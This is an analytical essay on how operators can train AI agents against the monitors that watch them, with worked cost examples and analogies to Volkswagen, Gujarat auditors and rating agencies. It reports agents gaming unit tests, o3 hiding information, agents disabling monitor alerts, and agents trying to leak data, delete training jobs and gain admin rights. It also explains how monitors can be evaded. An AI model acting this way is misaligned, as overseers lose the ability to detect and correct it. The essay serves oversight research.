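# Operators that can train their AI agents against the monitors that watch them

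## The agent, the monitor and the operator who holds both

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out tasks with many steps. It opens files, runs code, sends messages or moves money, and chooses each step based on the result of the last one. People cannot read everything these agents do, so companies use a second model, called a monitor, to watch them. The monitor reads the record of the agent's actions, and often the reasoning the agent wrote along the way, and scores the record for misconduct. If the score passes a chosen threshold, the monitor flags the record for a person or another program to review more closely.

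The operator is the organisation that trains, configures or runs the agent and is responsible for what it does. It may be the laboratory that built the model or a business that bought it. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale*, give the example of a bank whose agents verify new clients' identities, pull their credit histories and look for compliance risks. The bank wants to know when an agent goes wrong. Regulators now expect firms to watch their agents, and customers, insurers and independent evaluators have their own reasons to ask. Any of these parties is an outside principal if the monitor answers to it as well as to the operator.

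The operator uses the monitor to build a better agent, but doing so can make the monitor unreliable as evidence about the agent for the outside principal. The operator can train, select or prompt the agent until the flags stop, and the misconduct may continue without being flagged.

Today the same operator usually holds both the agent and the monitor. OpenAI and Anthropic each watch their own internal coding agents. According to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026), OpenAI monitors about 99.9% of that traffic, while people at Anthropic review roughly thirty summaries a week. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), its Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may review its decisions to move a model forward. Neither is an outside party. Even an outside party with access may depend on the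 operator's own models. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that OpenAI temporarily asked the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, to use only OpenAI models to process the full reasoning of OpenAI's agents. The institute said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

### How an agent learns

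Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, and a grader gives each attempt a numerical score called the reward. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights (the billions of internal numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the kinds of attempt that earned a high reward more common. Because this adjustment depends only on the reward, training also reinforces bad attempts that receive a high reward.

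OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) gives an example of what researchers call reward hacking. Researchers gave an agent a half-written program and told it to make all the unit tests (small automatic checks that the code works) pass. In one run, the agent set out to add a few lines that skipped every test. The grader would have recorded no failures, even though the program would have been no better than before.

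The researchers could see the hacking coming because the agent often wrote its plan in its chain of thought (CoT), the text in which a reasoning model works through a problem before it acts or answers. The agent used words such as "Let's hack", and GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, could pick out such runs with a simple prompt.

### What a monitor can read

A monitor can examine an agent's actions, its chain of thought (CoT) and its activations. The actions are the commands the agent ran, the files it changed and the messages it sent. The CoT is its reasoning text. The activations are the numbers the model computes as it runs, which a small classifier called a probe can check for patterns that tend to accompany misconduct.

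Monitors usually catch more misbehavior when they can read an agent's reasoning. In OpenAI's coding tasks, a monitor that read both reasoning and actions caught far more hacks than one that read only actions. *Monitoring Monitorability*, which tested frontier models more broadly, also found that CoT monitoring did better in practical settings. But access to reasoning can also reduce detection. Exame describes a simulated security test by AISI in which one OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, judged records where another, GPT-6 Astra, had committed a violation. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's published account gives neither the number of records nor a reason for the drop, so the result points to a risk but doesn't establish a general pattern. One possibility is that the monitor accepted a fluent justification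 for actions it would otherwise have found suspicious.

Of the three, activations came into routine use most recently. The system that OpenAI described in October 2026 starts with probes and passes what they flag to a reviewer model, which reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, as NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports. The reviewer also gets a random 5% of the activity that the probes let through, to check for anything they missed. Activity from OpenAI's frontier training runs and its internal coding traffic goes straight to the reviewer.

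How well monitoring works depends on the agent as much as on the monitor. Monitorability is how well an agent's misconduct can be detected from what a monitor can observe. It differs from faithfulness, which *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) defines as whether the chain of thought reflects the model's actual reasoning. A chain of thought may leave out much of the agent's reasoning and still reveal its misconduct.

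### The case that reasoning text is useful and fragile

The standard statement on the subject is *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025), which argues that chain-of-thought monitoring is imperfect, worth investing in, and easy to lose. The group came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, AISI and several research organisations, an unusual mix for a joint paper.

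Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model's written reasoning is useful for monitoring. The first is necessity. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information can pass through only a fixed number of layers for each word the model produces. The model therefore has to write out a long enough chain of dependent steps and read it back, using the text as working memory. If the most dangerous acts need long planning, some of that planning must appear in the text. The second reason is propensity, meaning that models tend to think aloud even when they could manage without it. Korbak and colleagues put less weight on this because a habit can change. They also concede that necessity guarantees only that some reasoning appears, which may not include the incriminating part, and that some serious harms may need little reasoning.

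The fragility comes from how the model produces its written reasoning. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards only the result, so the reasoning is under no direct pressure to look good. Korbak and colleagues list four ways the reasoning could become less useful to a monitor. Much more training on results alone could let the text drift out of readable English. Developers could start to grade the reasoning itself. Pressure on the agent's answers could also shape the reasoning. New designs could let models do their long reasoning internally, without having to write it out.

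They asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and weigh them when deciding whether to train or release a model. They also accepted that grading the CoT might one day make models safe enough to justify some loss of monitorability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, takes much the same position in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026).

Developers' later disclosures, collected in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), support this warning. OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease" in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. It also reported that the model can finish many more tasks without any CoT, which weakens the necessity argument in particular. Google DeepMind called monitoring Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" than monitoring earlier models, though it still found the text legible and informative.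 OpenAI released Astra anyway, and Davies and Bearman infer that a developer's concern for its reputation may not be enough to preserve monitorability.

### Recall, false alarms and a worked example

A monitor's recall is the share of real misconduct that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of proper conduct that it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging generally raises both, so whoever sets it is choosing between missed violations and wasted reviews. OpenAI tunes its probes to miss little and accepts the false alarms. False alarms are a burden for a smaller firm because somebody has to read them.

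Suppose a firm's coding agent makes 100,000 runs a month, and 500 of them contain a violation. The firm then trains the agent against its monitor. These numbers are invented.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Runs in the month | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Runs with a violation | 500 | 400 |
| Recall | 90% | 30% |
| False-alarm rate | 2% | 0.5% |
| Violations caught | 450 | 120 |
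| Violations missed | 50 | 280 |
| Clean runs flagged | 1,990 | 498 |
| All flags | 2,440 | 618 |

The training reduces violations by 100, but flags fall by three quarters while missed violations rise more than fivefold. The monthly report shows its readers only the flags. The people who review the flags wouldn't notice much either, because the share that are real violations only rises from about 18% to about 19%.

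An honest firm could file the same report. If its violations had fallen to 100, with recall still at 90% and a false-alarm rate a little above 0.5%, it would also show about 618 flags. So would a firm that had left its agent's conduct nearly unchanged but made the monitor less sensitive. This can happen gradually, and Help Net Security mentions staff trimming monitoring rules because they never flagged anything real. These firms differ in how many violations they miss, which can't be determined from the flags. Someone has to check the runs that the monitor passed. A random check of 5% of them would find two or three violations in the first month and about 14 in the second, if the checker can recognise what the monitor could not.

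### How much of the monitor the operator holds

"The operator has access to the monitor" can mean very different things. The scale below is a working one and not an industry standard.

| What the operator has | What it can do while developing the agent |
|---|---|
| The monitor's weights, with its prompt | Run a private copy on as many practice runs as it likes, with no outsider aware of it |
| The prompt only | Read what the monitor looks for and shape the agent's instructions and training with that in view |
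| A score for each run | Learn which runs the monitor marked down, and reward or discard them accordingly |
| Monthly totals | See whether flags rose or fell after a change, and choose between versions of the agent |
| Nothing | Work from its own idea of good conduct, or guess |

An operator with both the weights and the prompt has white-box access to the monitor. The order of the rows is rough. A monitor may be just a public model with a page of instructions, as GPT-4o was in OpenAI's coding tasks, and in that case anyone with the instructions has nearly the whole monitor. A score for each run can also matter more than the prompt, because reinforcement learning needs a number for each attempt and the score can serve as that number. Monthly totals are too coarse for that, but a firm that tries ten versions of its agent and keeps the one with the fewest flags has still selected against the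 monitor without training on it.

A monitor is accessible when the operator can use its weights, prompt or scores to develop the agent, and withheld when it is kept from the people and processes that shape the agent. A firm can have both kinds of monitor, and the case for withholding one depends largely on this. Current disclosure proposals hardly address whether a monitor is accessible or withheld. Davies and Bearman recommend that developers report five things, beginning with outsiders' access to raw reasoning text, but none covers the developer's access to the monitor.

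### Three ways to a clean record

An agent may hide misconduct on its own initiative. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) calls this scheming, "pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing some other agenda", and compares it to a stock trader who breaks the law for profit and hides the evidence. In controlled tests, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that evaluates models for deception, found that the model o3 withheld or distorted relevant information in 13% of cases. Training aimed at the problem reduced this to 0.4%. OpenAI said at the time that it had no evidence that deployed models were ready to start seriously harmful scheming.

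An agent needs both skill and inclination to hide in this way. In March 2026, The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking could shape long reasoning texts as instructed only 0.3% of the time, so the skill seemed scarce. By September, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra's control as "substantially higher" than that of its recent predecessors, though Davies and Bearman rightly add that a model able to disguise its reasoning may never do so. In October, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) reported OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had weakened an internal monitoring system and switched off its alerts during two coding tasks. The company said it had no satisfying explanation yet. It is too early to attribute the episode to the agents' own initiative, since something in their training may have taught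 them to do this.

An operator that wants fewer flags may also train for a clean record deliberately, by putting the monitor's score into the reward or telling the agent what not to write. This can go wrong even if the agent has no secret agenda, because training strengthens whatever scores well, and honest conduct is only one way to score well. OpenAI's researchers trained an agent this way as an experiment, and it kept cheating, less often but almost always undetected. An operator may want a clean record for reasons that aren't sinister, such as avoiding legal and reputational risk. Korbak and colleagues declined to recommend that developers show reasoning text to users, because that risk might push developers to make the text "look safe".

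An operator can also train its agent against the monitor without noticing. An engineer at the coding firm reads the flagged runs and repairs the training tasks that produced them. A manager picks the version of the agent with the better monthly figures. Each step is sensible, but over many rounds they select for agents the monitor does not flag. Korbak and colleagues describe this as evolutionary pressure across training runs. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists other routes, including reasoning text accidentally leaking into the grading and a reward that measures the wrong thing.

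All three can produce the same 618 flags and look alike from outside, but they need different remedies. Withholding a monitor from the operator keeps its scores out of the reward, whether or not the operator meant to use them, but doesn't give an agent that already hides on its own a reason to stop. A rule against training on the monitor's score would stop the deliberate operator if it obeyed, but the engineer and the manager could carry on as before without breaking the rule.

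## Why an operator might train its agents to pass their monitor

Outsiders can often work out what an operator stands to gain, even though they rarely learn what it intends. Fewer flags save the operator money and trouble immediately. Missed violations cause harm later, and some of that harm falls on customers or the public. The operator has a financial motive to stop the flags whenever the savings exceed its own share of the harm, however much everyone else loses. An outside principal needs rough estimates of the savings and the operator's share of the harm to judge this motive.

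### What the flags cost and who pays for the misses

In the worked example, the coding firm's flags fell from 2,440 a month to 618 after it trained its agent against the monitor. Each flag costs $20 to review, based on twenty minutes of work at $60 an hour. These figures, like the others in the example, are assumptions.

| | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cost of reviewing real violations | $9,000 | $2,400 | −$6,600 |
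| Cost of reviewing clean runs | $39,800 | $9,960 | −$29,840 |
| Total monthly review cost | $48,800 | $12,360 | −$36,440 |
| Review cost per violation caught | $108 | $103 | −$5 |
| Violations missed | 50 | 280 | +230 |

More than four fifths of the saving comes from no longer having to read false alarms, so a manager could sincerely call the change an improvement. Someone checking the review team's efficiency would also find nothing wrong, because the cost of catching each violation has barely changed.

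The firm saves $36,440 a month but misses 230 more violations, a saving of about $158 per extra miss. Leaving aside the cost of the training itself, society as a whole loses if the average missed violation does more than $158 of harm. The firm, however, counts only the harm it pays for. If each missed violation does $1,000 of harm, the extra misses do $230,000 of harm a month, but the firm still comes out ahead if it bears less than about 16% of that. When an agent leaks a client's data, or leaves a weakness in software that a thief exploits a year later, the firm's share could easily be smaller. The firm also doesn't know about the violations it misses, so this month's accounts include the saving but not the harm.

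The break-even point rises with the cost of a review, and is $792 when each flag costs $100 to review. An operator that needs lawyers or compliance specialists to read its flags therefore has more to gain from training its agents to avoid them than one that can use junior staff.

### Interruptions, computing costs and rivals

Some monitors block actions before they happen, so their false alarms also interrupt the agent's work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports error rates for one such monitor. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, used to ask users for permission before running commands or changing files, and they agreed 93% of the time. Auto mode hands most of those decisions to a monitor that reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. A fast filter, tuned to miss few oversteps, wrongly stopped 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic's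 own staff. Adding a second, more careful check cut this to 0.4% but raised the share of real oversteps that got through from 6.6% to 17%, measured on only 52 cases.

Anthropic adjusted the monitor here rather than training the agent against it, and published the downside of that choice. Still, the numbers show how much a product benefits from fewer interruptions, and an agent that rarely set off the monitor would provide the same benefit.

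Customers add to this pressure because they can often switch the checks off. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Business customers who used auto mode shipped about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to code), though firms that adopt it early may differ in other ways. Anthropic has also stopped charging customers on several plans for the computing that the monitor uses. This makes customers more willing to keep the monitor on, but Anthropic now has to pay for those checks.

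Developers also worry about rivals. In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo describe a "monitorability tax", the cost to a developer of keeping its models monitorable, weighed against the benefit to society. They fear that developers will switch to designs that don't reason in human language, because these might perform as well for less money. All developers might be better off if everyone kept readable reasoning, but one that did so alone could lose business to the others.

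A cheaper way to save money is to shorten the chain of thought, since every word of it takes computing power. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, expects this cost to give developers a strong incentive to penalise long reasoning during training. But OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that models with longer chains of thought are easier to monitor, so shortening them probably makes agents harder to monitor. Schulz also points to evidence that including a chain-of-thought monitor's score in the reward can improve an agent's task performance. A product team might therefore favour training against the monitor for reasons unrelated to oversight.

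### When someone else reads the flag count

Engineers use a flag count to find problems. Once a regulator, board, customer or insurer sees the same count, the operator's staff have a reason to lower it even if the problems remain. A customer's contract might cap the number of flags per thousand runs, or an insurer might base its premium on them. These cases are hypothetical, and the argument rests on how people respond to targets elsewhere, such as when some carmakers cheated on emissions tests. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the blogger thezvi compares reward hacking to the old story in which officials paid for rat tails and people started farming rats.

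A target for flags also penalises an operator that improves its monitor. If the coding firm had replaced a monitor that caught 60% of its 500 violations with one that caught 90%, the true flags would have risen from 300 to 450 with no change in the agent's conduct. An insurer that based premiums on flags would charge the firm more for detecting more of its violations. The firm could avoid the higher premium by keeping the weaker monitor, which requires no training.

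### Reasoning text as evidence in court

An agent may write in its chain of thought (CoT), in plain English, that it is about to break a rule. Anyone suing the operator after an accident would want to read that. Schulz mentions several reasons developers might train against a CoT monitor, one of which is possible legal pressure to leave no "incriminating reasoning traces" visible. He gives no example, but American court decisions about chatbot records make the concern plausible.

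Courts generally treat prompts, outputs and conversation logs like other electronic records, according to Katten's *Your AI Chats May Be Discoverable* (2026). A company in a lawsuit may have to preserve them and hand them over. In January 2026, a federal judge upheld an order for OpenAI to produce 20 million anonymised ChatGPT logs to news organisations and authors suing it over copyright, according to Jones Walker's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026). OpenAI had wanted to hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. In a Delaware case, the court repeatedly cited a chief executive's exchanges with ChatGPT, according to National Law Review's *AI Chats Are Discoverable—And Trigger Preservation Obligations*. Such records can be very damaging because they reveal a litigant's motives and state of mind. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Are AI Legal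 Chats by Non-Lawyer Officers and Directors Discoverable?* (2026) makes this point about executives who ask a chatbot for legal advice.

All of these cases concern what people typed and what a chatbot answered. They don't settle whether a court would treat an agent's written intentions as evidence of what its operator knew or wanted. But a cautious legal department may act before courts decide, and it can't safely delete the records, because courts can punish companies that fail to preserve evidence. The New York Times and other news organisations have asked a judge to sanction OpenAI, accusing it of deleting ChatGPT logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. So an operator has a reason to prefer an agent that never writes anything incriminating, and training could produce one without changing what the agent does.

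Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, describes a memorandum of 3 December 2026 in which Attorney General Todd Blanche told prosecutors to consider whether a company's records allow a reliable account of what an AI system did, and of the human instructions, decisions and warnings around it. The memorandum creates no new legal duties, but it gives companies a reason to keep good records. A company whose agent did serious damage while the logs showed only harmless reasoning would struggle to give such an account.

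The memorandum's attention to warnings could also give companies an unwelcome incentive to reduce the number of flags their monitors raise. If prosecutors treat those flags as warnings, every flag that nobody followed up becomes a sign that the company ignored a problem. A company can avoid this by reviewing its flags properly, but reducing their number is often cheaper.

### Reasoning text on display

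Many users like to see a model's reasoning. thezvi says that DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model, built trust and engagement by showing its reasoning in full. But a developer that shows the reasoning has to make sure it is fit for users to see. The Frontier Model Forum shares Korbak and colleagues' worry that publishing the reasoning would pressure developers to "sanitize" it.

DeepSeek applied some of this pressure in training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes scoring helpfulness on the final answer alone, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning, and harmlessness on the whole response, including the reasoning. DeepSeek's stated aim was to find and reduce risky, biased or harmful content, and nothing suggests that it wanted to evade oversight. But rewarding harmless-looking reasoning can teach a model to leave things out, whatever the developer's purpose.

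A developer can make reasoning presentable without training the reasoning itself. thezvi suggests having a separate model check the text and show users either the full version or a summary, while the original stays available for monitoring. A developer that displays reasoning without having considered something like this is taking a riskier approach to an ordinary product problem.

### How ordinary repairs add up

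Routine repairs at the coding firm can also make the flag count misleading, even if nobody intends it. Suppose the firm has five teams, each with a dashboard of flags and instructions to reduce the number. Their engineers close the loopholes behind the flagged runs. But nobody checks the unflagged runs, so the loopholes behind the 50 violations a month that the monitor misses stay open.

If the teams eliminate four fifths of the 450 violations that the monitor catches, 90 remain, along with the 50 it misses. The agent now behaves much better, but the monitor's recall has fallen from 90% to 64%. Recall fell because the teams removed violations that were easy to see, not because any agent learned to hide them. Anyone who still assumes 90% recall will underestimate how many violations remain.

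The problem gets worse if the agent finds new loopholes that the monitor doesn't recognise, because training will reinforce their use too. That could produce the 230 extra misses in the original example while each team's dashboard showed a success.

OpenAI's researchers raised this worry about their own work, in a passage that thezvi quotes. They could not tell whether fixing only the bugs their monitor found was pushing the model towards hacks the monitor could not find, and they had no empirical evidence of the effect so far. Schulz argues that the same selection occurs when developers use monitoring results to choose training methods or model designs. The reasoning is sound, but nobody seems to know how strong the effect is in practice. It may be negligible at first and become serious as repairs accumulate.

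The five teams also make responsibility hard to trace. Each engineer can explain every repair, and no one decided to weaken the monitor. An outside principal that looks only for an order to cheat will find none, and may wrongly conclude that the monitor is flagging less because the agents are behaving better.

### What developers and deployers can change

Operators with the same motive act differently depending on what they control. A developer such as OpenAI or DeepSeek trains the model itself, so it can put a monitor's score into the reward and shape how the model reasons. A deployer, such as the bank that uses agents to check new clients, starts with a finished model. It can write the agent's instructions, choose between models and sometimes fine-tune a model, which means training it further on the deployer's own examples. A deployer that downloads a model's weights and has the skill to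 run reinforcement learning can do most of what a developer can, on a small scale.

Most deployers can reduce flags more easily by adjusting the monitor than by training the agent. According to Anthropic, Claude Code customers can set which systems its monitor trusts, which kinds of action it blocks and which exceptions it allows. Anthropic keeps the rest of the monitor's instructions the same for everyone, and auto mode ignores permission rules broad enough to let almost any command through. Administrators can still turn auto mode off. An outside principal dealing with a deployer should therefore check for changes to the settings and the agent's instructions before worrying about training. Training records matter more when the operator is a developer.

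A deployer may also inherit a problem from the model's developer. If the developer trained the reasoning to look harmless, the bank's monitor will read that reasoning without any information about how it was trained. *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT* observes that published accounts of how developers train open-weight models (models that anyone can download) often leave it unclear what pressure they put on the chain of thought. Even a bank that has never changed its agent's weights therefore can't promise that nobody trained the agent against the monitor.

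### Reasons to want a monitor that works

Hidden misconduct harms operators too. Anthropic describes three actions by its own agents that the monitor stopped inside the company. One agent, after failing to upload a report to an internal drive, tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Another tried to shut down processes across about two thousand pods (small units of running software) and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs, the chips used to train AI models. A third needed only read access to billing records but tried to get full administrative control.

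Anthropic itself would have borne much of the damage from these actions, which changes the earlier calculation. One ruined training run could cost far more than the $36,440 a month that the coding firm saved. An operator therefore has a stronger incentive to keep a working monitor for misconduct that hurts the operator than for misconduct that hurts only its customers or strangers, so it may monitor very well for leaks of its own secrets and poorly for everything else.

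A reliable monitor can also help sell the product, because customers can leave the agent alone for longer. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one permission request contained a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while the monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, and Anthropic had a product to promote. But the gap is large enough to suggest that good monitoring has commercial value.

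thezvi goes further and argues that companies should pay a lot of extra computing for reliability on purely selfish grounds. He would rather have one employee he could count on than three he had to watch for cheating. He also admits that the short-term incentives point the other way and that other people bear many of the long-term costs. Both points can be true of the same company, and which one wins may depend on whether the people who set the budget expect to be there when the costs arrive.

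Some operators have acted on these reasons. Anthropic worked with Apollo Research, which supplied one set of attacks on the Claude Code monitor and kept a second set that Anthropic never saw. After Anthropic strengthened the monitor, the miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%. A company that only wanted fewer flags would have had little reason to ask outsiders to find what its monitor missed. OpenAI has added monitorability results to its published reports on several older models and released test data and code that other developers can use. When OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded reasoning text during training, Redwood Research examined its analysis and mostly agreed with it in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

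Staff and the public also watch for signs of concealment. Employees of the leading laboratories joined Korbak and colleagues in asking developers, including their own employers, to protect monitorability. A columnist in Business Day, a South African newspaper, suggested that OpenAI had moved towards less visible reasoning to have less to disclose before selling shares to the public. He acknowledged that he was speculating, and his column is not evidence of OpenAI's motives, but it does show the kind of suspicion a company can expect when its models' reasoning becomes harder to read.

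### Judging a particular operator

There appears to be no public case of a laboratory deliberately training a model to evade its monitor in order to pass oversight. DeepSeek's harmlessness reward is the closest published example, though it had a different purpose. The absence of a public case is weak reassurance, because outsiders see little of how developers train their models. Davies and Bearman checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclose about monitorability and found that none of the three reports all the measures they recommend. A laboratory that had trained for evasion would also have a strong reason not to disclose it.

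An outside principal therefore has to judge most operators by their incentives. It can ask for documents that show what people in the company gain or lose when the monitor raises more or fewer flags.

| What to ask for | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Bonus plans, contracts and insurance terms that mention flags | Whether anyone gains from a lower count regardless of conduct |
| Agreements on who pays when an agent causes harm | How much of the cost of a missed violation falls on the operator |
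| A history of changes to the agent and the monitor, with reasons | Whether flags tend to fall after changes made to save time or money |
| Legal advice or policies on storing and displaying reasoning text, where the operator will share them | Whether the operator sees readable reasoning mainly as a liability |
| The budget for reviewing runs that the monitor passed | Whether the operator wants to know what its monitor misses |

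The last of these may be the best evidence of an operator's intent. Reviewing unflagged runs costs money and can only turn up problems the monitor missed, so an operator that pays for it every month probably wants its monitor to work. Spending nothing on it doesn't prove bad intent, but it means nobody is checking the runs the monitor didn't flag.

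## Past cases of firms that could rehearse for their inspection

Firms in other industries have had the same motive to avoid bad inspection results, and some could practise for the inspection. Volkswagen knew how regulators would test its cars. Banks had the models that rating agencies would use to rate their bonds, and AI companies saw a leaderboard score for each version of a model they tried. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat could choose their inspector. These cases are a skewed sample because they include only firms that were exposed, and nobody can count the firms that rehearsed undetected.

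### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Carmakers must certify that the cars they sell in the United States meet emissions limits. The laboratory test follows a published driving cycle, so Volkswagen knew in advance how a car would be driven during the test. *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, a page by the US Environmental Protection Agency, describes software that detected when a car was being tested and turned the emissions controls fully on only then. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit for nitrogen oxides, which are a serious health hazard.

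The EPA's first notice of violation, in September 2015, covered about 482,000 cars, according to Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. A second notice added models with larger engines, which emitted up to nine times the limit. The total eventually reached about 590,000 cars.

More laboratory tests of the same kind would have found nothing, because the cars did meet the limit there. The discovery began with a small outside project, in which the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions on the road. Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014) put portable equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on set routes in California. According to ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S*, one car also covered nearly 4,000 kilometres,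 mostly on highways between California and Washington State, and two of the three were tested in the California regulator's laboratory.

Two of the cars were Volkswagens. On the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times, as WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports. The award for the project was about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

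The engineers could tell that something was wrong without seeing the car's software because they measured the same pollutant in conditions that the software did not treat as a test. Regulators demanded an explanation, and sixteen months after the engineers' report, Volkswagen admitted that the cars had a second set of engine settings meant to run only during certification, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felony counts and pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion.

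### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required certain highly polluting plants to hire private auditors to visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its auditor and knew the visit dates in advance. The formal safeguards looked strict, since an auditor could lose its licence for filing inaccurate reports and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

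But a plant could shop around for a lenient auditor. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that tested a different arrangement. It covered 473 plants, about half of them chosen at random for the new system. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the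 engineers'.

The researchers then sent the same engineers to a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors there had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The pattern was clearest for suspended particles, a form of air pollution.

| Share of particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors | Back-checks |
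|---|---:|---:|
| Plants that chose their own auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Plants with an assigned auditor | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, the new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at plants they were assigned to than at plants that had hired them. So the improvement didn't come simply from better auditors joining the experiment.

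The effect on pollution was smaller and less certain. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), mainly in water, with no clear change in air pollution. Capping extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, largely for them. Honest reports seem to have changed how a plant behaved only when it expected to be penalized for a bad report.

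J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the economists' research network, puts the fall in air and water pollutants at 28%, though the paper makes a weaker claim about air. The case study also reports that Gujarat adopted random assignment statewide in 2015, using software so that neither officials nor auditors could choose who audited whom.

The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because the plants received them as a package. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay helped. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on each other, because without back-checks a plant could still bribe its assigned auditor. An AI operator that chooses and pays its outside monitor could have the same influence over it as these plants had over their auditors, even if the operator never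 sees the monitor's weights.

### Rating models before the financial crisis

The banks that packaged debt before 2008 had something closer to white-box access. They bundled mortgages and other loans into securities called collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) and paid rating agencies to grade them. The banks also had the agencies' models, so they could test a planned deal and change the mix of loans until it got the grade they wanted, without lying about any of the loans.

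If a model used only borrowers' average credit score, a bank could combine very good borrowers with very bad ones and get the same grade as for a pool of middling borrowers, even if the mixed pool was much more likely to suffer heavy losses. The real models were more complicated, but a bank that searches for the cheapest deal with a top grade will tend to find the loans whose risk the model underestimates. It may not know that the model is wrong. Tax authorities keep their audit-selection formulas secret partly to prevent this kind of search.

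Investors learned how poor many of the ratings were when borrowers defaulted, too late for those who had already bought the bonds. Two studies from 2011, both cited by Duflo and colleagues, point to a conflict of interest behind ratings of this kind. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged CDOs more accurately than its ratings team, which was closer to the business. The difference between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the issuers of the debt and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

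Both results concern who pays the rater. The banks paid the raters and also had their models, so neither result shows how much of the damage came from the banks searching those models for errors. Their case still shows how an operator with a private copy of a monitor could look for its mistakes in the same way.

### Private tests on a chatbot leaderboard

AI companies have done something similar with much less information. Chatbot Arena is a public website where a user types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, in which a competitor of strength *a* beats one of strength *b* with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*). The press and the industry follow the resulting ranking closely.

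Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies tested many private versions of a model and published the score of only one. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the run-up to Llama 4's release. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a company that also enters models. They learned that other companies were testing privately when they asked the organisers why one of Cohere's models appeared so rarely. They then collected about 5,800 contests from the site to identify the hidden models.

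A company can gain from this without knowing how voters decide, because each score is partly luck and the highest of several scores will on average be too high. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by entering two identical copies of a model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059.

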